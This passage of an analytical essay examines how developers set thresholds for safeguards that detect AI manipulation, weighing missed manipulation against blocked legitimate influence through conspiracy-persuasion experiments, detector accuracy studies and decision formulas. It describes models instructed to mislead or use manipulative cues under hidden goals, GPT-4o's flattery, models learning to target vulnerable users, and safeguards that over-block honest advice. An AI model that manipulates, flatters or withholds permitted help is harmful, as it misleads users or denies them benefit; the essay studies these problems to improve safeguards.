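How much users lose from a safeguard therefore depends on what it blocks. The original participants thought they were talking to a neutral AI, so their conversations arguably failed the European Commission's test of openness about aims. They would have lost little if a rule had made the model disclose its aim, but a rule that stopped it from contradicting users with evidence would have removed about two thirds of the benefit.

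The second of the 2026 experiments used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue and by 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. The later messages therefore added much less than the first, which is some evidence against a rapid build-up of influence, at least within one conversation.

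Other follow-ups tested whether people were deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes a preregistered experiment with 955 participants.

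*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined conspiracy theories about events on which little debunking material yet existed. One experiment ran days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another ran shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked to a chatbot, some read a fact sheet and some discussed cats and dogs. The fact sheet on Kirk's killing acknowledged that the authorities had not revealed details of the suspect's motive.

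New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports two experiments with 1,514 people who believed conspiracy theories. The chatbot lowered belief by about seven points relative to the cats-and-dogs comparison group, roughly five to seven times the effect of the fact sheet. When evidence was scarce, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions. A developer that kept its model silent about breaking news would lose this benefit when other reliable information was hardest to find.

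The experiments discussed so far share authors with the original study, so replications by unconnected teams would carry more weight. The experiments also measured beliefs about facts, so they don't show how much people lose when a safeguard stops them from acquiring a new taste or ambition.

### The same conversation used to mislead

In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant.

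Measured in points of belief, missing the misleading conversation does about as much harm as blocking the honest one, so the cost ratio is close to 1. This is only a starting point, because adding a point of false belief may do more or less harm than removing one does good. Large changes were also more common after honest conversations. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in its favour.

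The researchers then told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When assigned to argue for the theory, the model now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The instruction removed most of the harm and preserved most of the benefit, which changing a detection threshold cannot do. Part of the reduction in harm came from the model refusing to argue for the theory. When it did argue for it, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

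### Are misses worse?

The case for a high cost ratio runs as follows:

1. People who have been manipulated do not notice, so they do not complain.
2. A changed preference defends itself, because the person now wants what the manipulation made them want.
3. One trained policy reaches everyone who uses the system.
4. Missed manipulation is therefore hard to discover, lasts a long time and affects many people, so a developer should accept many blocks to prevent one miss.

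The evidence mostly supports the claim that people do not notice when an AI misleads them. In the first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the honest model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and rated the two models about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversation. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, across all four experiments, the honest model's overall ratings were better by 0.23 standard deviations. People may have had some sense of the difference, but not enough for their ratings to serve as a warning of manipulation.

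Users who tried the GPT-4o update before launch liked it, but within days of the full release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown OpenAI that the model's flattery was a problem. Individual users can enjoy flattery while a company that sees millions of conversations can tell that something is wrong. But flattery is unusually easy to notice, so a model that quietly favoured one political party or brand might have gone undetected for much longer.

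There is less support for the claim that changed preferences resist correction. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points from its raised level and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed each false claim. People misled by a chatbot at home get no such debriefing. The effects of honest persuasion lasted two months, which suggests that uncorrected false beliefs might last as long.

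A preference can be harder to correct than a belief. Someone who learns that a chatbot lied about contrails has a reason to drop the belief, but someone who has come to enjoy angry videos still enjoys them after learning why the recommender showed them. Bob, who welcomes conspiracy material after his conversion, even has a reason to reject the correction. The conspiracy experiments don't test cases like the video viewer's or Bob's.

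A single policy reaches everyone, but so does a safeguard that a developer builds in through training. Scale therefore multiplies the cost of missed manipulation (C_M) and the cost of blocked legitimate influence (C_B) by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

Scale strengthens the argument only if pushing everyone in the same direction does extra damage, for example by removing the disagreement that helps a society find its mistakes. Altman appears to have a similar concern. The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* lists accidental AI persuasion as a greater worry for him than intentional takeover. But a model that stops discussing contested subjects also leaves people with less disagreement to learn from.

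### Are blocks worse?

Legitimate influence is probably far more common than manipulation in most assistants, as people who fear over-blocking often point out. This affects the number of errors, not the harm each one does. The calculation for choosing a threshold already includes the base rate, so also lowering the cost ratio because manipulation is rare counts it twice.

They add that preventing a change also influences people, since it leaves them to whatever else is shaping them. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, people in the control groups, whom the model did not challenge, kept almost exactly the same beliefs.

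A recommender has to show its users something, so every ranking influences them, and a designer who tries to preserve their current tastes is still choosing one future for them over another. A chatbot can decline to discuss a subject. If its silence leaves a user with a false belief, most people would blame the developer less than if the chatbot had produced the same belief by lying. But a general policy of silence is harder to excuse if the developer knows how many false beliefs it will leave in place.

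Finally, people can't see the benefit they lose to a block, because they don't know what they would have learned from an answer they never saw. The conspiracy believers might have been pleased if the model had left their theories alone, and only the comparison with a control group revealed what they would have missed. Users do notice refusals and a colder tone, and Altman's admission shows that a company can learn about this kind of error, at least when it irritates users. But complaints may mislead a developer about the losses that go unnoticed, since the people who complain about a block are not necessarily the people who lost most from it.

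Manipulation and blocked advice can both go unreported. A developer who sets a threshold by counting complaints will therefore give too much weight to blunt refusals and embarrassing flattery, and too little to less noticeable errors of either kind.

### Does manipulation correct itself?

Frank Easterbrook gave a different reason to fear wrongful blocks in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Courts in competition cases often cannot tell whether an unusual business practice helps or harms consumers. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, other firms have to avoid it too, and its benefits may be lost for good. When a court wrongly permits a harmful one, the firm's high prices attract competitors, who gradually erode its power. Easterbrook concluded that courts should prefer wrongly permitting a practice, because competition can correct that error. Critics such as Jonathan Baker have replied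 that new competitors often fail to arrive.

Even if Easterbrook was right about markets, his mechanism depends on customers noticing a bad deal and leaving. Overcharged customers can compare prices, but flattered users may be more satisfied than before, and a rival may have to flatter them more to win them over. Competition could then spread manipulation instead of eroding it. OpenAI had a reason to restore some of its old model's appeal, and in October 2025 Altman promised a ChatGPT that behaved more like "what people liked about 4o".

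People do discover some manipulation afterwards. When the man with the pension finds the product still on sale next week, he knows the assistant lied about the deadline, but he has already bought it. False beliefs may also spread less easily than their corrections. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the honest conversations, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the misleading ones, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, but neither increase was statistically significant. The posts were never published, so this is only suggestive, but it gives some hope that public discussion would weaken a false belief. Discussion seems less likely to reverse a change in someone's tastes,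 because nobody can refute a taste with evidence.

Wrongful blocks are also less permanent in AI systems than Easterbrook thought they were in law. A blocked user can try another assistant, and a developer can loosen a filter, as OpenAI said it would. Caution trained into a model is harder to find and remove, and if every developer trains in the same caution, switching assistants won't help. Easterbrook's argument fits that situation best, but it gives little reason to tolerate a recommender that changes people's tastes without their noticing.

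### The developer's costs and everyone else's

C_M and C_B should include everyone's losses, but the developer who sets the threshold bears only some of them. When a chatbot flatters a user and he gives it a thumbs-up, the company gains a satisfied customer while he and his family bear the consequences. When manipulation is pleasant, the developer can lose almost nothing by missing it, or even gain. Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

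Bad publicity can push developers the other way. A single conversation in which a chatbot encourages a delusion may lead to a lawsuit or a political attack, while a thousand vague answers about vaccines attract no attention. On such subjects, the developer loses little by blocking legitimate influence and stands to lose a lot by missing manipulation. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to be too lenient with influence that users enjoy and too strict with influence that might embarrass it. Fines under Article 5 correct only part of this, because the article sets a high threshold for harm.

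These errors also affect people outside the conversation. False claims linking 5G towers to the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks, according to New Atlas. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues apply the conspiracy dialogues to beliefs that have fed prejudice against Jews for centuries. If a safeguard blocks such a dialogue, Jews bear part of the harm and have no way of knowing about the block.

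### Who bears more of each error

Missed manipulation harms some users more than others. PC Gamer reports Altman as saying that most users can keep reality and fiction apart but that "a small percentage cannot". Suppose one user in a thousand is at serious risk. Restricting the model for everyone is worthwhile only if it spares that person more harm than the other 999 lose in total, which is plausible when the harm is suicide but much less so when it is a mildly bad purchase.

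Sometimes the same people are exposed to both errors. In the experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identification, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference. People who trust AI more are therefore harmed more both when a safeguard misses a lie and when it blocks a true correction. Blocks probably also do more harm to people who have nobody else to ask. If the woman with the savings has an accountant, a vague answer from the assistant is a nuisance, but otherwise it may be all the advice she gets.

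A developer can reduce this conflict by setting different thresholds for different users, as OpenAI planned to do by verifying adults' ages. Age is relatively easy to establish, but PC Gamer objects that Altman's promise not to reinforce delusions in fragile users depends on an AI being able to recognise them. If it can't, some fragile users will get the permissive version, and some healthy adults will still get the restrictive one.

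## How costs and base rates set the threshold

Once a developer has decided how bad a miss and a block are, the threshold follows by arithmetic. Suppose a detector reads a conversation and puts the probability of manipulation at p. Flagging it is a mistake only if the conversation is legitimate, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_B. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is manipulative, which has an expected cost of p × C_M. The safeguard should flag the conversation when

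p ≥ C_B / (C_B + C_M)

The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, C_M/C_B. If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the safeguard should step in when the probability of manipulation exceeds 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the safeguard should stop many conversations that are probably legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely honest.

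Many detectors produce a score instead of a probability. To convert one into the other, the developer needs the base rate, π, and the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among manipulative conversations than among legitimate ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a conversation is manipulative are the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). The same rule then tells the safeguard to flag when

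likelihood ratio ≥ (C_B / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

Flagging a conversation should require stronger evidence when manipulation is rarer and weaker evidence when a miss does more harm. Ferrer (2022) points out in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that costs and base rates matter only through one combined number. A developer who thinks that 0.5% of conversations are manipulative and that a miss is as bad as 20 wrongful blocks will therefore choose the same threshold as one who thinks that 5% are manipulative and a miss is as bad as 1.9 wrongful blocks. Developers who agree on a threshold may still disagree widely about how harmful a miss is.

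### One million conversations

In another invented example, 5,000 of a million conversations (0.5%) are manipulative and 995,000 are legitimate. The detector's scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. Psychologists call this separation d′, or "d-prime", and the detector in the first section's threshold table had a d′ of about 2.1. A score s standard deviations above the legitimate average has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′s − d′²/2), which here is exp(2s − 2). The best cut-off for each cost ratio follows from this formula.

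| Cost ratio | Flag when p is at least | Cut-off score | Manipulation caught (of 5,000) | Legitimate influence blocked (of 995,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.65 | about 250 | about 130 | 65% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.15 | about 2,200 | about 15,700 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.00 | about 4,200 | about 158,000 | 2.6% |

At a cost ratio of 1, the detector is hardly worth running. Ferrer recommends comparing any detector with the better of two simple policies, flagging everything and flagging nothing. At this ratio, flagging nothing does as much harm as 5,000 blocks, and using the detector does as much as 4,883, a reduction of about 2%. The reduction grows to 28% at a ratio of 20 and 68% at a ratio of 200.

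At the lowest cut-off, the detector makes about 38 wrongful blocks for each manipulative conversation it catches, so fewer than three in a hundred of its flags are correct. That error rate is acceptable if a miss is as bad as 200 wrongful blocks, as the developer has judged, though many people would call such a detector broken. Whether the developer's judgement is sensible depends on what a flag does. If the safeguard withholds the fund comparison from the woman with the savings, she loses useful information, and it is hard to believe that missing an ordinary dishonest sales pitch is 200 times worse. If the flag only adds a line suggesting that she check the deadline, a ratio of 200 is much easier to accept.

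The calculation assumes that the cost of each flag doesn't depend on how many others there are. At the lowest cut-off, the safeguard flags 16% of all conversations, and users who see a caution that often may stop reading them. The cautions would then prevent less harm than the developer expected. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) makes a related point about detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model reads. Harmless prompts dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-positive rate can make a detector unusable.

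### Capping the false-positive rate

Developers who would rather not quantify the harm of manipulation can instead set a maximum false-positive rate and catch as much manipulation as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the best test under such a cap flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends the approach for problems like disease screening, where errors cause harms, such as anxiety and pain, that are hard to measure precisely.

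Caps also have a practical advantage. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) argues that cost-based methods provide no probabilistic control over error rates. Users and regulators can understand and check a promise to block at most one legitimate conversation in a hundred, but few could check a promise to treat a miss as 20 times worse than a block.

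A cap on the false-positive rate implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. In the million conversations, a 1% cap puts the cut-off at 2.33, where the detector catches about 1,860 manipulative conversations and blocks 9,950 legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio at that score is about 14.2, so by the second formula this cut-off is the best one only if a miss is as bad as blocking 199/14.2, or about 14, legitimate conversations. A 5% cap implies a ratio of about 55, and a 0.1% cap a ratio of about 3.

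The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. The same 1% cap would imply a ratio of only 1.3 if 5% of the conversations were manipulative, and about 141 if 0.05% were. A developer who keeps the cap at 1% while manipulation becomes ten times as common is acting as if each miss had become a tenth as bad. This seems backwards, so it is worth recalculating the implied ratio whenever the base rate changes.

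Developers can also exceed a cap on false positives by accident, because they have to estimate the threshold from a sample. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* notes that no estimated classifier can both approach the ideal one as data accumulates and guarantee staying under the cap in a finite sample. If a developer tests 1,000 legitimate conversations and sets the threshold so that the detector flags ten of them, the true false-positive rate will exceed 1% nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of staying under a 1% cap, the developer would have to allow only five flags in the sample, and the detector would catch less manipulation.

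### When nobody knows the cost ratio

The arguments about harm leave the cost ratio uncertain, so suppose a developer can say only that it lies between 20 and 200. The threshold is then between 0.5% and 4.8%, so a safeguard that acts only when manipulation is more likely than not has too high a threshold for any ratio in that range.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing detectors by their average cost across the plausible range of cost ratios. Researchers more often compare them by accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences.

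A developer who can say how likely each ratio is can also choose the best threshold by averaging the ratios, weighted by their likelihood. This works because, with the cost of a block held fixed, the total cost rises linearly with the ratio. If ratios of 20 and 200 are equally likely, the developer should use the best threshold for a ratio of 110.

A developer who can't assign such probabilities can use minimax regret instead. A threshold's regret is its extra cost compared with the best threshold for the true ratio, and the developer picks the threshold whose worst regret is smallest. The table gives regrets for the million conversations, measured in blocks.

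| Threshold chosen as if the ratio were | Regret if it is really 20 | Regret if it is really 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 258,000 |
| 91 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| 200 | 103,000 | 0 |

The threshold in the middle row is the minimax choice. It catches about 3,640 of the 5,000 manipulative conversations and blocks about 81,000 legitimate ones. The threshold in the bottom row suits someone confident that a miss does 200 times as much harm as a block. If the true ratio is 20, that threshold does as much harm as 174,000 blocks, compared with 100,000 for switching the detector off.

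Minimax regret has two weaknesses. It depends only on the ends of the range, so someone can lower the threshold by insisting that the ratio might be 2,000, without showing that this is likely. It also depends on which cost is uncertain. The table fixes the cost of a block and varies the cost of a miss. If the developer is instead sure about the miss and unsure about the block, the same range of ratios gives a threshold for a ratio of 49 instead of 91. The method is most useful for avoiding very bad choices, and the thresholds for 49 and 91 are both much safer than the threshold for either end of the range.

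### Referring doubtful cases

A safeguard has options besides blocking and passing. Ferrer gives the example of a doctor reading a brain scan, who can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Similarly, an AI developer can send a doubtful conversation to a human reviewer or attach a warning to it.

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for when a system should refer a case instead of deciding it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version in which both kinds of error have a cost of 1. If a referral costs c, the system should decide for itself when the probability of manipulation, p, is below c or above 1 − c, and refer everything in between.

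The same reasoning works when the errors have unequal costs. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1, a miss costs 20 and a review costs 0.2, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. If p is the probability that a conversation is manipulative, passing it costs 20p on average, which is less than the cost of a review when p is below 1%. Blocking it costs 1 − p on average, which is less than the cost of a review when p is above 80%. The safeguard should therefore pass conversations below 1%, block those above 80% and send the rest to review.

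With these thresholds, the detector would block only about 55 of the million conversations by itself and send about 92,000 to reviewers. It would still miss about 1,290 manipulative ones, but the total cost, including the reviewers' time, would be 38% lower than with the best single threshold.

Few companies could review 92,000 conversations in every million, so some methods limit the share of cases that a system may refer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes one such method, by Pietraszek. If the company can manage about 20,000 reviews, its best policy is to act as if each one cost 0.8, which means passing conversations below 4% and blocking those above 20%. The cost of a review can also differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) builds this into Chow's rule. For example, having a stranger read an intimate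 conversation about a marriage is worse for the user than having one read a sales pitch.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the manipulation they see and wrongly block a tenth of the legitimate influence, review is worthwhile only when the probability of manipulation is between about 1.9% and 14%. Above 14%, it is better to block the conversation outright, because letting manipulation through does 20 times as much harm as blocking something legitimate. Human review is a good answer to uncertainty only if humans can tell manipulation from legitimate influence clearly better than the detector can.

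Unlike a review, a warning doesn't settle whether a message is manipulative. In the experiment with disclosed tactics, the disclosures removed nearly 80% of the agent's effect on people's beliefs. If a warning also removes 80% of the benefit of honest advice, it is no better than blocking 80% of suspicious messages at random, and the better of passing and blocking would always do at least as well. A warning is worth having as a third option only if it protects people from manipulation more than it puts them off good advice.

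### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

Some misses are worse than others, although the discussion so far has treated them as equal. The formula still applies, because the safeguard can calculate a separate threshold for each conversation. Elkan did this for card payments. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it otherwise. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

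If manipulation by an AI assistant could cost someone the price of a pair of shoes, missing it might be only twice as bad as blocking legitimate influence, which puts the threshold at 33%. If it could cost someone their pension, missing it might be 100 times as bad, which would lower the threshold to about 1%.

A serious subject calls for a lower threshold only when it raises the cost of missing manipulation by a larger factor than the cost of blocking legitimate influence. Manipulating a patient into refusing cancer treatment could kill her, but so could blocking an honest argument for accepting it. If both costs are 50 times higher than they are for advice about shoes, the threshold is the same. The cost of a miss plausibly rises more when the decision is irreversible and the user could easily get good advice elsewhere or safely wait for it.

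The right threshold also depends on the detector's purpose. In *DACTYL*, a study of AI-text detectors, Thorat and Caines (2025) note that a high threshold may suit a plagiarism checker, because false positives mean wrongly accusing students. A company that filters AI-written text out of its training data can accept a lower threshold, since it loses little by discarding some human writing. A developer could use the same manipulation detector with a low threshold to choose conversations for study and a high threshold to block messages.

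### One threshold or many?

A miss also harms some users more than others. Suppose that a tenth of the million conversations are with vulnerable people, for whom one miss is as bad as 200 blocked legitimate conversations, and that for everyone else one miss is as bad as 20. The best single threshold is the one for the average ratio, 38 to 1. It catches only 57% of the manipulation aimed at the vulnerable group, compared with 84% at that group's own threshold. It also blocks 3.4% of everyone else's legitimate conversations, compared with 1.6% at their own threshold. Using a separate threshold for each group lowers the total error cost by 17%.

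That saving assumes that the developer knows who is vulnerable. If a test identifies 70% of the vulnerable users and wrongly tags 10% of the others, only about a third of the saving remains. Estimating vulnerability to protect people also creates a risk, because a manipulative system could use the same information. The language models that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, learned to recognise users who would reward harmful encouragement.

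Fairness is harder to settle. In this example, the safeguard blocks 16% of the vulnerable group's legitimate conversations, ten times the rate for everyone else. A man with a history of depression could reasonably complain that he gets worse financial advice than his brother because of a diagnosis that has nothing to do with money. A defender of separate thresholds can reply that the cost of a block should include this complaint, and that if it is serious enough, 200 was the wrong ratio for him. The disagreement is then about costs again, but a developer who never asks such users how blocks affect them will probably underestimate the cost of a block.

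People may also differ in how bad they consider each error to be for themselves. Flores and colleagues discuss prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh those outcomes differently, so any single ratio overrides some patients' preferences. An assistant could let users choose how cautious it should be, which requires no guesses about their mental health. But Alice in effect chose a threshold when she told her assistant to refuse her fast-food orders, and the assistant talked her out of it. A user-chosen setting needs some protection against such persuasion, such as a delay before the user can relax it.

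Varying the threshold by subject and type of harm seems the best starting point, because it accounts for many of the differences in how serious errors are without classifying users. Users' ages and their own choices can justify further adjustments. Adjusting the threshold based on guesses about who is vulnerable is harder to defend, unless the possible harm is so grave that even an inaccurate test prevents a lot of it.

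### When the probabilities are wrong

All these thresholds depend on the detector's probabilities being calibrated, which means that about 5% of the conversations it gives a probability of 5% are manipulative. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores which only rank cases correctly are not enough for a threshold derived from costs. A detector could rank every conversation perfectly and still report 10% whenever the true figure was 2%. With a threshold of 4.8%, it would then flag a large group of conversations that it should pass.

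Akinrele and Gowda, citing Guo and colleagues, note that neural networks are often overconfident in this way. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled data so that its confidence matches how often it is right.

Another remedy is to try many thresholds on labelled data instead of using the formula. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compared the two approaches for a detector of malicious edits, treating a false positive as worse than a miss. The threshold that worked best was consistently higher than the one calculated from the costs. Once a false positive was more than 30 times as bad as a miss, the best threshold was 1, and the detector was useless. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, because if fewer than 97% of the edits scored at 97% are malicious, a calculated threshold of 97% is too low.

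Both remedies tie the detector to the data used to fit it. If only the base rate changes, the detector's probabilities can be corrected with a simple general formula that Elkan proved. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of manipulative and legitimate examples. A detector trained this way might give a conversation a 90% probability of being manipulative, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true base rate is 0.5%, the corrected odds are 9 to 199, a probability of about 4.3%. At a cost ratio of 20, the safeguard should let that conversation through. The correction works only if the manipulative conversations are still the same kind as before, and so are the legitimate ones.

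Such a formula doesn't help when the texts themselves change. Thorat and Caines tested this by simulating the use of two detectors on student essays. They chose thresholds at which each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the human-written essays in their own test set. They then applied the same thresholds to essays from other collections, including English essays by students at a South Korean university and AI-written essays altered to avoid detection.

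| Detector | Human essays flagged, original set | Human essays flagged, new set | AI essays caught, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, standard training | 0.99% | 92.88% | 90.14% |
| DeBERTa, trained to do well at low false-positive rates | 0.99% | 2.98% | 88.98% |

On the new essays, the first detector flagged human writing slightly more often than AI writing. Its threshold was only 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 100, but raising it to 50 still left 91% of the human essays flagged. The detector could still tell the essays apart to some degree, because another of the paper's measures indicates that a far stricter threshold would have caught at least 40% of the AI essays while flagging under 30% of the human ones. Nobody could have found that threshold from the original set, where this detector had looked like the better of the two.

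The second detector's failure is less dramatic but easier to overlook, because a university that monitored only precision would not have noticed it. The false-positive rate tripled, but precision stayed at about 97% because AI essays made up more than half of the new set and only about a quarter of the original one. On 75,000 human essays, roughly the number that Vanderbilt University submitted to a plagiarism checker in 2022, the higher rate would increase the number wrongly flagged from 750 to about 2,200.

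Unlike the university, a developer looking for manipulation can estimate its detector's false-positive rate without labels. When manipulation is rare, nearly every conversation is legitimate, so the false-positive rate is close to the share of all conversations that the detector flags. If a detector set for a 1% false-positive rate starts flagging 3% of conversations, and at most 0.5% are manipulative, its false-positive rate must be at least 2.5%. The developer needs a new threshold whether the false-positive rate has risen or manipulation has become much more common. A fall in recall is much harder to see, because even if the detector stopped catching manipulation altogether, the share of flagged conversations would drop by less than half a percentage point.

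## How well manipulation can be detected today

The detector in the million-conversation example had a d′ of 2. Real detectors have done both better and much worse. Most are general-purpose language models that read a conversation, or a single reply, and judge whether it is manipulative. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on the test conversations.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

A text-based detector can find manipulative tactics but can't measure whether they worked. The Google DeepMind experiments that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 measured both the tactics and their effects. They covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, people rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with a model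 for at least five turns, while a control group read six cards with arguments for one side. Everyone rated the proposal again, and could then sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group that shared their view. In the health experiments, people chose between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative cues. In the table, "strengthened" is the share of people who moved at least half the remaining distance to the intended end of the scale, among those who started neutral or leaning that way. "Switched" is the share who crossed to the intended side, among those who started leaning the other way.

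| | Told to use manipulative cues | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, the version told to use cues used them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. The two versions changed minds about equally often, and the differences in this effect were not significant. A detector that counted cues would still rate the version told to use them as far more dangerous.

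The manipulative instructions made a larger difference in health, where 55% of people switched supplements with them and 41% without them. The researchers had checked their method for scoring cues only on the policy conversations, so they scored cues only there. It therefore isn't known whether cues explain the health result. The effects also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

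In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant were associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. People may dislike scare tactics and resist them, or the model may use fear only after someone has resisted its other arguments. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to build a detector.

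A detector that reliably finds manipulative cues may still be poor at detecting harm. This matters less to someone who defines manipulation by its process, since trying to frighten a person into agreement wrongs them even if it fails. But a developer who wants to prevent bad decisions can't assume that removing the cues will remove the influence. The version with fewer cues still had a hidden goal and argued only one side.

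### The accuracy of the cue judge

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search replies for the eight cues, and validated it on 499 replies from 271 real and synthetic conversations.

For the easier part of the test, two to five outside experts labelled clear examples and clear non-examples of each cue. The judge's accuracy was 94.8%, with 92.8% precision and 93.8% recall. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clear non-examples.

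For each cue, the harder part consisted of up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obvious non-examples. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. Against their labels, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%.

Neither part shows how often the judge misses subtle manipulation. The easier examples were clear by design, and a reply could enter the harder set only if the earlier judge had detected something in it. If both versions of the judge miss a tactic, the 93.8% recall excludes those misses.

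The judge makes fewer false alarms on ordinary helpful replies. In a separate set of synthetic conversations, a language model played the participant and the assistant was told to help it reach a decision. The judge flagged 1.9% of the assistant's replies. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate was only about 2%. If that rate also holds for the real policy conversations, about a fifth of the flags behind the 8.8% figure were false alarms. At that rate, if only 0.5% of replies contained a cue, about four in five flags would be wrong.

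### Opposite errors

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) reports a detector that rarely raises false alarms but misses most manipulation. The project began at a hackathon and used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to play both assistants and users. The simulated users faced eight kinds of decision, from choosing lunch to reporting misconduct at work. About four in five assistants had instructions to support the user's goals, and the rest had instructions to lead the user to a decision that contradicted those goals.

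*Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) introduced a technique in which the detector first summarises what each speaker is trying to achieve, then uses the summaries and the conversation to decide whether there was manipulation. When it had to answer yes or no, a detector using this technique wrongly flagged 15 of 6,520 benign conversations and missed 1,077 of 1,472 malicious ones (73%). (The paper's abstract reports zero false positives, but its results show up to four for each kind of decision.) Pi and colleagues then had the detector score each conversation from 0 to 10. At a threshold of 2, which worked best, misses fell to 295 (20%) and false alarms rose to 129 (2%).

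Among the million conversations, 5,000 of them manipulative, the scored version would catch about 2,660 more manipulative conversations than the yes-or-no version but block about 17,400 more legitimate ones. Switching to the scored version is worthwhile if missing a manipulative conversation is at least 6.6 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold on the same conversations they used to report its accuracy.

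The test also included few if any examples of the legitimate influence that a safeguard is most likely to block, such as an honest assistant talking a woman out of her plan to invest in a speculative fund. The benign assistants in the 6,520 conversations went along with what the user wanted, while the malicious ones worked against it. A detector could therefore do well on the test by noticing disagreement, but it would then block the honest advice about the fund. The researchers also counted every conversation with a malicious assistant as manipulative, even though many of these assistants openly contradicted the user, so the detector may have been right not to flag some of the conversations recorded as misses.

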